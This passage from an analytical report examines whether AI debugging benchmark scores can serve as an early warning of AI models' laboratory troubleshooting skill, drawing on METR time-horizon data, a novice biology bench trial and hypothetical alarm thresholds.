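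A software score can also come first because it takes less time to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that testing a model on its software tasks usually takes one to two weeks. The bench trial occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running, according to METR (2026). Even if a model's debugging and laboratory skills improved on the same day, researchers would learn about the debugging first. However, the written biology tests that developers already use are about as quick as software tests, so speed is a reason to prefer software scores to bench trials but not to those tests.

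### How stable is the gap?

If laboratory skill always followed software skill by two years, a software score would be a useful forecast even though the levels differed. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, contest mathematics and the use of a computer through its screen. The method assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

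1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t / h))),

where β measures how much harder longer tasks are. At METR's typical value of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes completes half of all 100-minute tasks and about 35% of 200-minute tasks.

Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. With equal growth, it is easy to turn such a ratio into a delay:

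delay = log₂(ratio) × doubling time.

A ratio of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a ratio of 100 is 6.6. At four months per doubling, visual computer use was 21 to 27 months behind, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years.

The delay between software and laboratory troubleshooting stays constant only if both improve at the same rate. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months in software and every six months in laboratory troubleshooting, where it starts 64 times shorter. Laboratory troubleshooting needs six doublings, or 36 months, to reach the present software level. A year later, software has doubled three times and laboratory troubleshooting twice, so the gap has grown to seven doublings, or 42 months. These numbers are invented, but the difference in growth rates is well within the range METR found across software, mathematics and science questions. Self-driving improved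 much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

METR's comparison includes no laboratory or chemistry troubleshooting, though it lists ProtocolQA among the tests to try next. Written science questions were in the same group as software, which suggests a small gap for written diagnosis. Diagnosis from photographs of gels may be more like visual computer use, where poor perception held models back. The year's delay between written and image questions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests fits this. The gap between software and the laboratory may therefore be different for each kind of laboratory evidence.

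The time a person takes to complete a task may also be a poor measure of its difficulty in a laboratory. METR found that models did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than about short ones, probably because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. A PCR takes hours, mostly because the machine has to heat and cool the tubes, but this wait does not make a blank gel harder to explain. A laboratory time horizon would have to count only the time people spend thinking and working.

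Even for software, equal ratios of human task time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If laboratory tasks behave the same way, models might stay at 2 minutes for a while and then reach 30 minutes very quickly, in which case a forecast that assumes a steady delay behind software would be wrong.

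Errors in the horizons also cause errors in the delay. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of delay at four months per doubling. Estimates for single models are less precise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

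In May 2026, METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

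Deciding which experiment to run next also requires judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The test comes from the startup Gamow Labs and is separate from LABBench2. For each decision, an agent saw the earlier records and had to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers derived from what the laboratory decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints suggested they had the necessary knowledge.

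Debugging and laboratory work both require choosing which test to run, so this skill ought to carry over. Astra's difficulty here is somewhat surprising given its high debugging score, but in software it can run many quick tests, so it has less need to choose well. The result is only suggestive, because there were only 20 tasks, each agent attempted each task once, and the laboratory's own choice was not necessarily the best one.

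Faster progress would shorten the warning even if the domains still improved in the same order. Newsroom America also mentions a study in which METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If every domain improved twice as fast, a 24-month delay between domains would shrink to 12 months, but growing cells for a bench trial would take just as long.

### Do software scores beat simpler predictors?

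A model's release date is easy to look up, and Epoch AI publishes a general capability index for many models. A debugging score is worth adding to these only if it improves predictions of laboratory troubleshooting skill.

The general index is hard to beat. Suppose every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r = 0.68, the median that Epoch AI found between categories. A single software test then correlates at 0.68 with a laboratory test. The average of k benchmarks correlates with it at

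r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r),

which is 0.81 for ten benchmarks. The software test accounts for 46% of the variation in laboratory scores, and the average for 65%. If the software test is already one of the ten, giving it extra weight does not help, because in this example it has no special connection with the laboratory. For the premise to hold, debugging must share something with laboratory troubleshooting that it does not share with mathematics or general knowledge.

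A held-out prediction test, of the kind Zhu used on other benchmarks, could show whether debugging skill predicts later laboratory troubleshooting skill. Researchers would collect debugging, biology troubleshooting and chemistry troubleshooting scores for the same models. They would also need a general index that excludes every laboratory test, so that it doesn't contain any of the results being predicted. They would fit the prediction on older models and test it on newer ones, because an early warning has to work on models that do not yet exist. Leaving out one developer at a time would show whether the prediction works for a company whose training methods are unfamiliar.

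The test would compare two forecasts of each laboratory score. One would use release date and the general index, and the other would add the debugging score. The improvement is

1 − (mean squared error with debugging) / (mean squared error without it).

A value of 0.2 would mean that debugging scores reduce the squared error by a fifth, and a value of zero or less would mean that they don't improve the prediction. To test whether debugging scores are a leading indicator, the researchers would also have to use the best debugging score at one date to predict the best laboratory score six or twelve months later. That is harder because a few years of data contain only a few separate periods of that length.

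The number of models needed depends on how strong the special connection is. Let ρ be the correlation between debugging and laboratory scores that remains after adjusting for c other predictors. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% standard, researchers need about

(2.8 / artanh ρ)² + 3 + c

models, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With release date and the general index as the other predictors, that is 31 models if ρ is 0.5 and 87 if it is 0.3. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so the real requirement is higher.

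OpenAI's system cards cover too few models for this test and leave out chemistry, though Astra's debugging performance jumped without a matching jump in biology, which is some evidence against the premise. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to run the test because it has tested more than 30 models and has questions or tasks in all three domains. If most of those models attempted all three sets, the Institute could run a rough version now and publish only the prediction errors, without revealing any hazardous question or any model's score.

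### From test scores to the bench

Even a perfect forecast of written scores would be of limited use if those scores did not reflect what people can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without models. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, so they had to find a method and work out why it failed.

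The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. There was also a warm-up task in measuring small volumes and a further task in measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

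| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. In the full group, there was no significant difference on any single task. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with models did significantly better at growing cells (80% against 63%).

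Other results also suggested that models helped modestly. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is a better guide than the result for all three core tasks, which depended on nine people, but it still does not rule out zero effect.

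The trial was too small to answer the question because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does not show that the models gave no help. It also does not cover people with laboratory training.

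The same generation of models looked much more useful on written tasks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a separate UK AI Security Institute study, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of a group with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Good written answers therefore came well before any clear gain in laboratory work.

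One reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions. They know which details matter and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may leave out the crucial observation or fail to notice a wrong answer. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, unlike in the Institute's internal studies.

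The models' own mistakes were another reason. Before assembling anything in the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 had used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those had also used the right method. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded.

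If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. This estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it shows how better work at a computer could lead to more successful experiments, which is the most plausible way for software skill to carry over to the laboratory. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made several of the earlier mistakes, and repeating the trial with current models would test whether this happens.

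Other evidence suggests that AI progress in computer-based work reaches the laboratory slowly. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Benchmarks can overstate practical ability even within computer-based work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A debugging score may therefore overstate how well AI troubleshoots real software, and even skill with real software may be slow to carry over to the laboratory.

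### A software alarm in numbers

An imperfect predictor can still be a useful alarm, depending on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. In a hypothetical example, researchers test 40 models on debugging and in harmless bench trials. Ten of the models clearly helped novices at the bench and 30 did not. The alarm goes off when a model's debugging score reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Helpful models caught | Misses | False alarms |
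|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 70% | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With a threshold of 60%, the alarm goes off for 14 models, of which 8 (57%) are helpful at the bench. It doesn't go off for the other 26, of which 2 (8%) are helpful. Since a quarter of all the models are helpful, the alarm is informative whether or not it goes off.

Lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% avoids one miss but adds six false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than six times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering it from 70% to 60% avoids three misses and adds four false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than one and a third times as harmful. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm as well as on the models.

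The misses would probably be systematic. A model trained extensively on laboratory text but little on code could be very helpful at the bench and still score below 60% in debugging. Developers of biology models might produce several of these, and the alarm would miss them all. Counting misses only among general-purpose models would then make the alarm look more reliable than it is.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as models improve. A threshold of 60% on OpenAI's research bugs would have separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra. Once every new leading model scores above 60%, crossing the threshold is no more informative than the model's release date. Researchers could keep raising the threshold, but they would need new bench trials to know where to set it.

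### Triggering tests, replacing them and ruling out risk

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently test their models on biology separately rather than inferring biology skill from software performance, and OpenAI compares its models with a high-scoring expert on laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic uses a much more general measure for a different risk, the acceleration of AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets the threshold at overall capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research. A general measure suits that risk because the concern is the overall pace of progress, but a concern about AI helping to fix failed experiments requires a measure of troubleshooting in particular.

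Software scores are easiest to defend as a trigger for direct laboratory tests. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary trial, and a miss delays a trial that another signal may still prompt. METR puts the cost of the trial with 153 novices at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for building the Virology Capabilities Test. Six unnecessary trials of that size would cost $11.4 million. The real cost could be much lower, because most of the expense is fixed and researchers can add another model to an existing trial cheaply.

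METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used for each release are still good guides. On that schedule, an alarm based on debugging scores would matter mainly when the scores jumped soon after a trial ended. Developers could also use the alarm to decide when to start building safeguards, which takes months. METR recommends having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

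This approach assumes that developers can correct a mistake after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result. Developers cannot do this once people have downloaded the model, so a trial that begins after release comes too late, and a missed warning is far more serious.

Replacing laboratory tests with software scores would require much stronger evidence. In the invented example, a 60% threshold would miss two of the ten helpful models and lead developers to restrict six models that gave novices no clear help. Without laboratory results, nobody would discover either kind of mistake. Written questions about harmless experiments would be a better replacement, since they are also cheap and quick and are much closer to the skill in question. It is uncertain how well they predict performance at the bench, but software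 scores share that uncertainty and also depend on whether skill with code transfers to biology or chemistry.

Debugging scores are least suited to ruling out risk. A low score can rule out a danger only if the danger requires the skill the test measures. Developers could once argue that models that scored below experts on biology questions were unlikely to give expert help. METR points out that this argument no longer works, because models now outscore experts on most of those tests. A low debugging score never supported the same conclusion, because a person can diagnose a blank gel without knowing how to program, and a specialised model might too.

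When the invented alarm does not go off, the chance that a model is helpful at the bench falls from 25% to 8%, which is too high to dismiss if the possible harm is severe. To lower that chance to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the alarm would have to catch 97.6% of helpful models. To establish that detection rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test more than 120 helpful models without a miss.
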